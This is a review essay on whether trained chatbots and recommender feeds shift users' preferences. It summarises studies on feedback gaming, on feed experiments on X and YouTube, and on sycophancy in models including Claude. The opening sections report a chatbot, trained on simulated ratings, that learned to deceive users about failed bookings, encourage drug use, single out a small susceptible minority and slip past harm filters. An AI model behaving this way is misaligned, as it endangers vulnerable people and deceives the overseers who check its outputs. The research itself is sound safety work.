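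In each round of training, the chatbot talked to another language model, which played users in thousands of situations and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The top sixteenth of conversations counted as a thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as a thumbs down. The researchers trained the chatbot on these labels and repeated the process with the updated version until the ratings stopped rising. They did this in four settings.

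| Setting | Reaction built into the users | What the chatbot learned | Kind of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy: the user is tempted by a harmful habit | They like being told to give in | To encourage drug use, theft or violence | Flattery |
| Booking: the booking fails, but the user can't see this | They dislike errors | To claim success, ignore the failure or talk the user out of booking | Mostly deception |
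| Advice: the user is unsure about doing something harmful | If they do it, they enjoy it and may rate later replies higher | To leave out the risks, so that more users do it | Manipulation of a decision |
| Politics: the user's question reveals their views | They prefer replies that match their ideology | To agree strongly, even with extreme views | Flattery |

Before this training, the model behaved acceptably except for some bad replies in the advice setting. That changed within a few rounds. In one of the sample conversations that Williams and colleagues published, a chef who has survived an overdose is anxious about a food critic's visit, and the chatbot tells him that a small hit of heroin is a great idea. In another, it tells the user that a restaurant booking succeeded, although the reservation system was down. Three of Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters,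 developed the same kinds of behaviour.

Most of these cases do not involve a shift in the user's preferences. The chef already wanted permission before the chatbot replied, and the couple falsely believe they have a reservation. Williams and colleagues call this "feedback gaming" and think "tampering" fits deeper, more lasting changes, such as changes in someone's values.

Two behaviours come closer. In the advice setting, a simulated transplant patient is torn about skipping a dose of the medicine that prevents organ rejection. The chatbot encourages them to skip it, and they come back delighted. This resembles the story of Alice, compressed into two replies. But the researchers had instructed the simulated user to have a good experience, and they acknowledge that this part of the set-up is unrealistic. In the booking setting, the chatbot sometimes made the user less keen on a trip, for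 example by raising doubts about the weather, so that the failed booking no longer mattered. A real person might stop wanting to go. The experiment did not test whether any change would last, and the simulated user does not exist after the conversation ends.

The chatbot also learned harmful behaviour from short conversations, with only one or two rated replies each in the main experiments. When the researchers tried up to ten rated replies, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. So the results do not show whether a chatbot could learn to change someone slowly over many conversations.

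### Finding the susceptible users

Many people who are tempted by heroin would give a thumbs down to a chatbot that encouraged them to use it. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the users in the therapy setting into two groups. Susceptible users rated encouragement highly, while the others wanted the chatbot to talk them out of it. The chatbot had notes on each user, as if from earlier conversations, which contained hints about the user's group.

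Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. A shorter post about the work, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs*, adds that susceptible users received about as much harmful advice when they were rare as when they were common. The researchers suggest that the number of examples the chatbot sees matters, rather than their share of the total. They point out that a model can learn about Paris without 5% of its training data being about Paris.

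The notes may have made targeting too easy, since they described the susceptible users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues checked this with populations in which half the users were susceptible. In one version the only clue was the user's favourite colour, red for susceptible users and blue for the rest, and the chatbot learned to target susceptible users even faster. In another version the opening messages and notes were identical, so the chatbot could only tell users apart by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with others, so it could work out whom to target but made mistakes. The researchers expect these percentages to depend on how common susceptible users are, and the checks do not show how well the chatbot would find a 2% minority from conversation alone.

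Targeting makes the problem harder to detect. The chatbot trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, probably because the test questions contained none of the cues that set off its harmful behaviour.

### Safety training and filtering

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first mixed in existing safety data, replies that people had judged more or less harmful. Even when this made up 75% of the training data, it reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly. It did improve the chatbot's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer relying on those tests might have concluded that the remedy had worked.

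The researchers also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried four versions of this filter, including one with a long list of principles and one that used the harmful conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often helped, but no version was best in every setting. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from learning to lie that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot instead learned to steer people away from booking, which is harder to notice.

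The filter failed in two ways. In the booking and advice settings, it missed many of the subtler manipulations, even though the researchers had told it that users could not see booking errors and that hiding them was deceptive. In the therapy and politics settings, it removed most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from what was left. The researchers suggest in their post, but have not established, that the chatbot extrapolated. If the slightly worse of two acceptable replies consistently gets the higher rating, training may push the chatbot further in that direction, beyond anything in the data. If it did, checking each conversation for harm would not be enough, and developers would also have to check whether the ratings consistently favour the slightly worse reply.

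### What the chatbot wrote about its reasons

The researchers also asked a trained chatbot to write out its reasoning before replying and told it to keep questioning its own motives. The reasoning offers some evidence about whether such a system plans its influence. The chatbot rarely wrote that it would exploit a user's weaknesses. Far more often, it argued that the harmful advice was good for the user. In an extreme example, the reasoning included a statement that thousands of doctors were certain the user would die if he took methamphetamine, yet the chatbot advised against the drug in only one of 20 replies.

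Williams and colleagues call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", where RL stands for reinforcement learning. Their training rewarded only the replies and never involved written reasoning, so the justifications were a by-product. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at a reply, as the researchers note, so we can't tell from the justifications whether the model intended to manipulate anyone.

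### How much was built in

The instructions in this experiment contributed a lot to the flattery and lies that training produced, so those results are not very surprising. The model that gave the ratings was told that a susceptible user tempted to overspend would like the chatbot to approve of the overspending. The booking chatbot was told that users would not know about an error unless it mentioned one.

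Three results are more informative because the instructions did not guarantee them. A few rounds of training overcame the model's earlier safety training, the model singled out a small minority of users, and it switched to a subtler tactic when a filter removed the obvious one. Williams and colleagues argue that these results matter if even a small share of real users give this kind of feedback. That seems likely, since some people want validation for bad decisions. But to target them, a real chatbot would also need enough of their ratings and reliable signs of who they are.

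The researchers did not run the experiment on people, which would have been expensive and ethically difficult. They cite a 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, which found that training on human feedback can lead models to mislead paid human evaluators about whether an answer is correct. This is evidence that models can deceive real people, but not that they change people's preferences.

Meta has since trained a larger model on the reactions of real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) rewarded Llama 3 70B for helpfulness, safety and replies likely to earn a "Love" reaction, a heart that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a message. In a live test that assigned users at random, the version with the most weight on hearts received them at a 28% higher rate than a version trained without that reward. Its tone became more positive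 and bubbly, while its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. When optimized too strongly for hearts, the model began to repeat closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because people often leave a heart at the end of a conversation.

So training can raise real people's approval of a chatbot without making it more helpful. But Han and colleagues did not replicate the work by Williams and colleagues. Han's team measured reactions to the chatbot, and a rise in heart reactions can't establish whether the chatbot treated susceptible users differently or changed what anyone wanted.

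## Do recommender systems in use change what people want?

Recommender systems in use can change the ratings people give, the accounts they follow and, by small amounts, some of their political opinions. There is much less evidence about whether they change what people want. Unlike the simulations, the studies in this section mostly used real participants, but researchers could only record what people answered or did, over periods ranging from minutes to a few months.

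### Ratings that follow the prediction

Some services show a predicted rating beside an item, for instance that you would probably give this film four stars. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013), in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, tested whether such a number affects the rating people give after watching. In their first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom. The researchers told most of them that a recommender system expected them to rate it either 1.5 or 4.5 out of 5. They had made up both numbers. The average ratings, from about 30 people per group, were:

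| When and how viewers saw the prediction | Told 1.5 | Told 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the episode | 2.78 | 3.48 |
| After the episode | 2.88 | 3.43 |
| Before the episode, from a system described as still in early testing | 2.83 | 3.08 |

People who saw no prediction gave the episode 3.22.

The prediction had about the same effect when people saw it only after the episode, when it could no longer change how much they enjoyed watching, so it seems to have influenced them while they were deciding what to answer. The difference in the bottom row was not statistically significant, so people gave a number more weight when they had reason to trust the system, rather than moving their answers towards any number on the screen.

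In the second experiment, the researchers took a real recommender's predictions for 197 people and left them unchanged, raised them by 1.5 stars, lowered them by 1.5 stars or hid them. Relative to the system's original predictions, people who saw raised predictions gave ratings about half a star higher than people who saw lowered ones. In the third experiment, 61 people rated jokes, and their ratings moved by about 0.35 stars for each star the researchers added to or subtracted from the prediction.

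Companies normally feed ratings like these back into the system as evidence of what people like. Suppose a viewer would rate a film 3.5 without seeing a prediction, but the system wrongly predicts 4.5. If each star of error in the prediction shifts the rating by 0.35 stars, the viewer gives the film 3.85. The company then measures an error of 0.65 stars, although the prediction was off by a full star, and trains the next version on 3.85 as the viewer's true opinion. The viewer's taste in films hasn't changed, but the recommender has produced part of the approval by which the company judges it.

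A single error like this shrinks as the system learns. A similar viewer who is shown 3.85 stars gives about 3.6. But if the company always displayed one star more than its model predicted and kept retraining on the results, ratings would settle about half a star too high.

Displayed predictions also affect what people will pay. In *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues describe a later experiment in which people bought songs at a price they named themselves. Raising the displayed prediction by one star raised what they were willing to pay by almost 20%, even when they had to listen to a sample first. The effect therefore isn't limited to careless survey answers, but the experiment doesn't establish that people liked the songs more, since someone might reasonably take a high prediction as a sign that a song will grow on them.

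Social media feeds usually show no predicted rating, which limits how far these results apply to them. Adomavicius and colleagues report that lists of recommended items without ratings had no detectable effect on later judgements. But average ratings from other users shifted people's answers about as much as personal predictions did, and the number of likes on a post is a similar signal. Little research has examined whether the effect lasts as long as a day.

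### Switching X's feed on and off

In 2023, users of X could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active US users to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks that summer and paid them to stay on it. The final survey had 4,965 respondents.

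The effect depended on which feed people had used before. Among the quarter or so who had been on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm ended up 0.12 standard deviations more conservative than those who stayed, on an index of opinions about policy and current events. A shift of that size would move someone from the middle of the group to roughly the 55th percentile. For example, 25.2% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. The people who switched did not become more partisan or more hostile to the other party.

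For people who had already been using the algorithm, switching it off had no detectable effect on any of these opinions.

Gauthier and colleagues think the algorithm has a lasting effect because it changes which accounts people follow. Among users who began on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithm followed at least one conservative account afterwards, against 8.0% of those who did not switch. If everyone then used the chronological feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts would be 60% higher for people who had been assigned the algorithm, so some of the change would persist. People who had long used the algorithm also kept following the same accounts after it was turned off.

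This is decent evidence that the follows persist, but weaker evidence that the opinions do. The researchers infer that opinions last from the difference between the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off. They did not switch new users of the algorithm back off it and survey them again months later. People who choose a chronological feed may also react differently to the algorithm. Those in the study were older and better educated than the others. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that a trait like the desire for control might explain part of it.

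The experiment shows an effect, but it can't show that X's training rewarded the change in opinion. Engagement rose among people who switched to the algorithm, but more popular posts could have caused that even if no one's politics had changed. The average post in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes as the average post in the chronological one. The algorithm also showed conservative posts about 20% more often than the chronological feed did, and liberal posts only 3% more often. A feed that introduced people to accounts that suited their existing tastes could produce much of the same pattern.

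The asymmetry may help explain earlier results from Facebook and Instagram. In experiments run around the 2020 US election and published in 2023, academics working with Meta replaced algorithmic feeds with chronological ones, removed reshared posts or showed people fewer posts from like-minded sources. None of these changes detectably affected polarisation or other political attitudes, but all of them took something away from people who already used the platform. Gauthier and colleagues point out that a 2018 experiment in which people left Facebook altogether did reduce polarisation, as one would expect if those who stay keep seeing the accounts they already follow.

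### Reordering the posts

Switching between two feeds changes many things at once. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only the position or number of polarising political posts. A browser extension sent each participant's X feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party or support for political violence. A post counted as polarising if it expressed at least four of them. The study lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, with the feed altered for the last seven, and 1,256 people completed it.

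In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension pushed polarising posts far down the feed, and participants felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than a control group did, on a scale from 0 to 100. In the other, with 529 people, the extension added polarising posts, and participants felt 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are uncertain, and the first could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. Participants probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, since 74% noticed no effect on their experience of X.

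Posts also affected people's moods, but only briefly. In short surveys that Piccardi and colleagues placed in the feed, participants who saw fewer polarising posts reported less anger and sadness. The difference had disappeared by the survey at the end of the study.

The researchers found no significant change in likes, reposts or time on X. If hostility towards the other party doesn't make people use a feed more, training for engagement doesn't reward a recommender for creating it. Such training could still create hostility as a side effect, because political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, and a system that promoted them would promote some hostile ones too. The experiment may also have been too small to detect a modest change in use. In a comment published by Science Media Centre Spain, an expert noted that the participants already had highly political feeds and took part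 during a heated election, which may have made the effect larger than usual.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer and larger test, with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. The researchers compared the platforms' own rankings with five alternatives. One promoted posts that showed compassion or curiosity and demoted insults and outrage, and another inserted news from 95 outlets of varied politics. On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt about their own party and the other one by 1.5 points out of 100. The researchers' main index of polarisation changed by 0.027 standard deviations.

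Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. The ranking that inserted news produced the largest estimated fall in polarisation of the five and one of the clearest declines in reported experience. A company that chose between rankings by asking users about their experience would probably have rejected it. On average, the alternatives cut active use by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook but raised it by 0.32 minutes a day on X.

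Ranking by engagement can also select posts that make people feel worse. Stray and colleagues cite work by Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025), who found that Twitter users felt angry or sad when they viewed the political tweets recommended to them. A feed trained on replies would count a furious reply as a success, even though the reader might well say, if asked, that they would rather not see more posts like the one they answered. A feed can therefore select posts quite different from those people say they want, even when their preferences haven't changed.

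### Half an hour on a copy of YouTube

A common fear about YouTube is that each recommendation leads to a more partisan video. To test this, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built an imitation of YouTube with real videos and altered versions of YouTube's own recommendations. Participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each next video from four suggestions, up to five videos in all. In the slanted version, three of the four suggestions shared the political slant of the video just watched, compared with two in the balanced version. The average session lasted 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*.

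Three of the four experiments used this design. The fourth assigned people to a fixed sequence of videos that either stayed at the same level of extremity or became steadily more extreme. Across all four experiments, with 8,883 people, the recommendations had no substantial effect on opinions about the issue, hostility towards the other party or trust in the media. They did change which videos people chose and how long they stayed. The first video, which the researchers chose, shifted moderates' opinions somewhat, so the method could detect persuasion.

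A 2024 study by Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues tested the real YouTube with automated accounts, sometimes called counterfactual bots. According to a summary by Liu and colleagues, the bots first copied the viewing histories of real users and then switched to moderate videos, and YouTube's recommendations soon stopped reflecting the earlier, more extreme history. Because the bots were programmed to switch, the study can't show whether months of extreme videos would have left a person less willing to do so.

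### What the null results leave open

Brief experiments are better at detecting quick effects than slow ones. Suppose a feed moved people's opinions by 0.01 standard deviations a week. Over the seven weeks of the X experiment, the change would total 0.07. Gauthier and colleagues could easily have missed a change of that size among people who switched to the algorithm, because their estimate for this group has a margin of error of roughly 0.08 in either direction. If the change continued at the same rate for two years, it would reach about one standard deviation, which is a very large shift in opinion.

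However, it might not continue at the same rate. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users adjust to a new ranking within about three months, and suspect their six-month study captured the settled effect. The six-month effect was also no larger than the one Piccardi and colleagues found after a week, although the two teams changed the feeds differently and their measures don't quite match. There is no sign yet that effects keep building up, at least for hostility between parties.

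In its account of the X experiment, the University of St.Gallen suggests that opinions on current issues shift fairly quickly, while political identity may take far more than several weeks to change. The results are consistent with that explanation, but also with feeds having no effect on political identity.

An average can also hide a small group of susceptible people. If 2% of users moved by a full standard deviation and nobody else did, the average would shift by 0.02 standard deviations, less than the smallest effect that Stray and colleagues detected. In the simulation of chatbot users described earlier, a system learned to target a group of just that size. The feed experiments also changed the feeds of only scattered individuals, while their friends and the people who write the posts carried on as before. Changing everyone's feed might alter what people post.

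None of this is evidence that slow or hidden change is happening, but the results count against the claim that recommendations rapidly radicalise large numbers of people. Anyone who still believes that claim should say what kind of experiment would change their mind.

### Changed tastes or changed menus?

Suppose a company's records show that a man watched mostly cookery videos in January and mostly political ones in December. The recommender may have given him a taste for politics, or an election or a new friend may have got him interested and the recommender then adapted. A good recommender adapts to new interests quickly, so its suggestions and its users' tastes will change at about the same time, whichever changed first.

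This problem affects several well-known findings about YouTube. In one study that Liu and colleagues review, Ribeiro and colleagues followed nearly six million commenters and found that people who commented on moderately extreme channels were more likely than others to comment on more extreme ones later. That pattern would appear whether the videos changed people or people already moving in that direction sought them out. Other researchers tracked people's browsing and found that viewers often reached videos through links on other websites, and that the audience for extreme channels was largely existing subscribers. Those subscribers may still have first found the channels through a recommendation.

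People also can't click on what the system doesn't offer. If a music service stops suggesting jazz to a listener, she may well listen to less of it even if her taste hasn't changed. Adomavicius and colleagues describe such data as missing not at random, and they note that recommenders make the problem worse by mainly showing items they predict people will like.

Random assignment ensures that the groups given different feeds did not differ beforehand, on average, so a later difference in behaviour is very likely an effect of the feed. But people with identical tastes may behave differently only because the feeds offer them different choices. In the imitation YouTube, someone choosing at random would pick a video with the same slant as the last one 75% of the time under slanted recommendations and 50% of the time under balanced ones.

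To isolate a change in taste, researchers would need to give people different recommenders for a while, then offer everyone the same choices, and ideally do so again some months later. The lists of followed accounts in the X experiment come fairly close to this, since anyone can follow any account. But a user who followed a conservative activist may have changed tastes, or may have discovered someone whose posts he would have enjoyed a year earlier.

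### Attitudes, beliefs and tastes

Most of the field experiments measured political attitudes, such as how warmly people feel towards a party, rather than beliefs or tastes. Stray and colleagues did test people's knowledge of the news and found no significant improvement, even among those whose feeds included extra news. The laboratory experiments came closest to measuring taste in the ordinary sense, but the ratings they collected changed when tastes probably hadn't. None of these experiments would have detected a feed that made someone less interested in long books without changing their politics.

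The clearest candidate for a preference shift is one of the smaller results from X. People who switched to the algorithm gave conservative policy priorities more weight, by 0.11 standard deviations, and what someone wants the government to address first is a kind of preference. But the priorities included crime, immigration and inflation, and someone who has read many posts about crime may rank it higher because they now believe it is rising, while caring about safety as much as before. The survey answers don't distinguish this change in belief from a change in preference.

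These teams also did not report asking whether people endorsed the change. Stray and colleagues asked about experiences on the platforms, which is different from asking whether someone is glad to dislike the other party a little less. Participants who did not notice any change could not have answered that second question. It may not even make sense to ask individuals about effects this small. A difference of two degrees shows up in the average of several hundred people, but one person's answer could easily change by more than that from one week to the next.

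## Do people approve of chatbots that distort their judgement?

People tend to rate a chatbot more highly when it takes their side, even if its support gives them a less accurate view of their situation. In experiments, a single flattering reply or conversation made people more certain that they were right in a quarrel, and they rated the flattering advice as better. Ratings of real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude mostly show the same pattern, although ratings were low when users regretted what they had done.

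### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 language models endorsed something a user had done or was thinking of doing. The models included GPT-4o, whose flattery had caused OpenAI trouble the year before. They answered three sets of messages:

- 3,027 requests for advice, which people had also answered
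- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was in the wrong, all of them posts where readers had blamed the writer
- 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document

The models endorsed the user's action in 51% of the Reddit cases and 47% of the harmful cases. On the requests for advice, humans endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the paper reports a rate 48% higher for the models.

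The headline result is that AI affirmed users "49% more often than humans", and news outlets such as The Decoder repeated it in nearly those words. The figure is almost certainly a difference in percentage points. For advice, the paper labels its results with the difference from the human endorsement rate of 39%. A 48-point difference puts the models at about 87%, more than twice the human rate, whereas a 49% relative increase would put them at about 58%. The headline number also matches the average of the differences, which are 48, 51 and 47 points. A ratio can't be calculated for the Reddit posts, because the human rate there is zero.

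That zero results from how the researchers chose the posts. The percentages also leave out replies that neither endorsed nor rejected what the user did. The typical model took a clear position on only 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice and 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful statements, so it explicitly endorsed a harmful act in roughly one reply in ten. Cheng and colleagues consider their count conservative, because a reply that helps without questioning the plan can also imply approval.

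In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to *Science*, which published the paper, Meng (2026) accepts that the experiments show flattery changing people's behaviour but questions the comparison with humans. The human answers came from popular online comments and from experts. Meng argues that these may not reflect ordinary social life, where people flatter each other too (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*).

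Cheng and colleagues agree in their published reply that no single comparison is right, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. For their comparison, they chose people with no stake in the quarrel because users often take AI to be neutral, and they got similar results with paid online workers instead. They leave open whether friends would side with the user more or less often than strangers do. The disagreement affects the 49-point figure but not the experiments, because those compared one kind of reply with another.

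### A flattering reply about a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the Reddit forum. Readers there had blamed the poster, but GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. Participants then read a reply that either endorsed what they had done or agreed with the readers. In the third experiment, people recalled a quarrel of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that either supported them or disapproved.

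The table gives the estimated difference between the flattering and the disapproving version, in points on seven-point scales.

| Outcome | Imagined quarrel, reply warm or machine-like (804 people) | Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as human or AI (801 people) | Own quarrel, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
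| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in its competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Intention to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The effects on judgement were about half as large in the live chat as in the first experiment. That makes sense, since people know much more about their own quarrels than ones they have just read about. Even so, people who talked to the flattering chatbot felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends. They were also 13% more inclined to come back with similar questions.

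In messages to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of participants who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattering ones.

A warm, chatty style made no difference to how much the replies swayed people, so making a chatbot sound more neutral probably wouldn't reduce its influence. Participants trusted a reply less when it was labelled as written by an AI rather than a person, but it influenced them just as much. Flattery had a stronger effect on people who considered its source objective, and participants often described the flattering chatbot as fair or honest. High ratings from those participants may partly reflect a false belief that they had received an impartial opinion.

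Whether the flattery distorted anyone's judgement depends on who was at fault. A crowd of readers had already decided against the person in the imagined quarrels, but nobody had judged the participants' own quarrels, and some participants may well have been right. The researchers assigned the chatbots at random, so both groups should have contained about the same share of people at fault, and their average verdicts can't both be accurate. But we can't tell from the experiment which chatbot misled people more, since one that always disapproves will mislead anyone who did nothing wrong.

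The experiments also had no neutral chatbot, so the gap in the table could be because flattery made people more self-righteous, criticism made them humbler, or both. Cheng and colleagues left one out because people often took neutral replies as agreement.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, did use a neutral chatbot, which presented several points of view without taking a side. In an experiment with 1,099 people, a flattering chatbot did not make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than the neutral one did. In a separate three-week trial, users of a flattering chatbot felt more certain of their views than users of a chatbot that challenged them, but no more certain than users of a neutral one. These results suggest that some of the gap Cheng and colleagues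 found came from the criticism. But if people hear neutral replies as agreement, the neutral chatbot may have been mildly flattering too.

There is other evidence that disagreement changes people's views. In *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026), 1,035 people talked to chatbots that argued against their most polarised political opinions, and those opinions became less extreme. A company whose chatbots avoid disagreement because users dislike it therefore gives up influence that many people would consider good for those users.

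Ibrahim and colleagues also had 500 people talk briefly to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, without labels and in random order, and then choose one to continue with. Most (54.6%) chose the flattering one. They tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one more often said that it gave the most objective advice. So at least some people seem to know what they are choosing, and a person who wants comfort after a bad day isn't making a mistake by preferring the chatbot that offers it. But a developer would be making a mistake by treating that choice as a judgement of the advice.

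### What users thought of real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), a team that included Anthropic researchers, looked for conversations that might distort users' judgement in ordinary use. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, they had Claude models sort and summarise the conversations. The models looked for three kinds of risk:

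- Beliefs: the chatbot might, for example, confirm a user's suspicion that relatives and colleagues are conspiring to watch him.
- Value judgements: the user leaves moral questions to the chatbot, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
- Actions: the chatbot makes personal decisions for the user or writes messages that the user sends word for word.

Sharma and colleagues call this the potential for distortion. A doctor also has the potential to mislead a patient who depends on medical advice, but most doctors don't.

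Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, which related to beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations (about one in 1,300). Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of conversations about software.

The researchers took a separate sample of 563,612 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between October 2024 and November 2025. Users gave 79.8% of them a thumbs up. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs up more often than average, for all three kinds of risk.

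This need not mean that the chatbot talked people into liking it. In conversations that risked distorting beliefs, it seldom invented false information and more often confirmed what the user already suspected. Users had usually asked for that confirmation, and then built on it. A man who asks whether he is crazy to think his neighbours are following him, and is told he is right, may give a thumbs up because he got the answer he wanted.

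The people who give ratings are also unusual. Most users never click either button, and those who do may be reacting to a conversation that went especially well or badly. People who disliked the chatbot's flattery may have stopped using it, and so no longer rate anything. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every subject area, so it can't be explained simply by people rating personal conversations more kindly than technical ones. But they could not see how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

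Timing may also explain part of the difference. The share of positive ratings across all conversations rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025, and conversations with potential for distortion became more common over the same period. Sharma and colleagues compared conversations with that potential with the average for the whole period. If such conversations were twice as common from June 2025 onwards as before, their rating would be about one percentage point above that average even if users rated them no differently from other conversations in the same month.

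### Why some distortions got good ratings and others did not

The researchers then looked in the text for signs that distortion had actually happened. Conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs still received better ratings than average, but those in which the chatbot had distorted a user's value judgements or actions received much worse ones.

The examples suggest the reason is that people can't notice a belief is false while they still hold it, but someone who sends a message that sounds nothing like them may learn within minutes that it was a mistake, when the other person blocks them. Some users came to believe in elaborate conspiracies and thanked Claude for opening their eyes. They ended relationships or lost money as a result, and most still held the belief when the conversation ended. Others sent a former partner or a relative a message Claude had written, then came back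 to say that they had regretted it instantly or that "it wasn't me".

Much of the contrast, however, comes from the rules for counting cases. The researchers told the classifying model to count a distorted belief if the user clearly expressed a false belief that came from the conversation or had deepened in it. Regret could serve as evidence but was not required. A distorted value judgement counted only if there was evidence that the user had adopted a moral view from Claude and later regretted or disowned it because of Claude's influence. An action counted only if the user regretted it and connected it to Claude.

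The cases involving values and actions include only people who were unhappy about what had happened, so their low ratings are unsurprising. The opposite applies to beliefs, since a user who writes "thanks for opening my eyes" is giving evidence of a distorted belief and also sounds satisfied.

Using different rules is reasonable because a researcher can check whether a medical claim is false, but has no similar way to check whether a value is really the user's own. People also change their minds after honest reflection, and Sharma and colleagues did not want to count that as distortion. When they have only a single conversation, the user's regret may be the best evidence.

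But this rule leaves out Alice, who stopped caring about her health and was glad. If she had told Claude she was happy with her new attitude, the model would not have counted her case, no matter what caused the change. The low ratings therefore show only that people who regret a change in their values disapprove of chatbots that cause it.

The paper also seems inconsistent about whether any distortion of values occurred. Sharma and colleagues report finding none in their analysis of 1.5 million conversations, yet they later give a low approval rate for conversations in which it did occur. That rate probably comes from the other sample, which covers more than a year and may contain a larger share of conversations that went wrong. When they describe how distortion changed over time in that sample, they discuss beliefs and actions but not values, so there were probably few cases involving values,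 and the low approval rate deserves little weight.

In the December sample, 0.048% of conversations showed actual distortion of beliefs and 0.018% showed actual distortion of actions. The researchers consider these figures lower bounds, since many people who regret following a chatbot's advice never go back and tell it.

### Testing a preference model

Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which predicts ratings and is the kind of model developers use to tune chatbots. It had been trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless replies.

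They first had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations, each ending with a user's message that invited a distorting reply, and kept the 360 most likely to produce one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each. They used the preference model to pick the best reply from small groups and then from larger ones. Its preferences affect the result more strongly in larger groups, so if it favoured distorting replies, their share among the winners should have risen as the groups grew.

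The share hardly changed. The preference model sometimes chose a distorting reply over a better one, but it neither consistently favoured such replies, as one might have expected from users' ratings, nor consistently rejected them. A developer who relied on this model alone would therefore have little protection if something else in training encouraged distortion.

The test defined distortion broadly. In one published example, a user who has a report due and laundry to do, and who hasn't eaten by one in the afternoon, asks for help deciding what to do first. A direct answer could count as taking over the user's decision, though most people would welcome the suggestion to have lunch. The model that graded the replies was also inconsistent, sometimes giving different grades to identical advice because one version added a phrase such as "but you know best".

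### Liking a chatbot less and wanting it more

Ratings of single conversations can't show how people will feel after weeks of use. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied longer use by 2,028 adults in the United Kingdom, who talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They distinguished liking (how pleasant people found the conversations) from wanting (how strongly people wished to continue). One can change without the other, as when a smoker craves cigarettes that no longer give much pleasure.

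The researchers made five versions of one of Meta's Llama models by adjusting its internal activity along a single direction. The versions ranged from a cold, formal chatbot to one that sought a relationship with users by joking, claiming to have feelings and confiding in them.

At first, participants found the warm, relationship-seeking versions more engaging than the cold ones, by 11 points out of 100. By the twentieth conversation the difference had shrunk to 4 points, as people became slightly bored with the warm versions and grew to like the cold ones more. Developers who ask for ratings after a single conversation would therefore overestimate how much people will prefer the warm chatbot a month later. People never found the warm versions more helpful.

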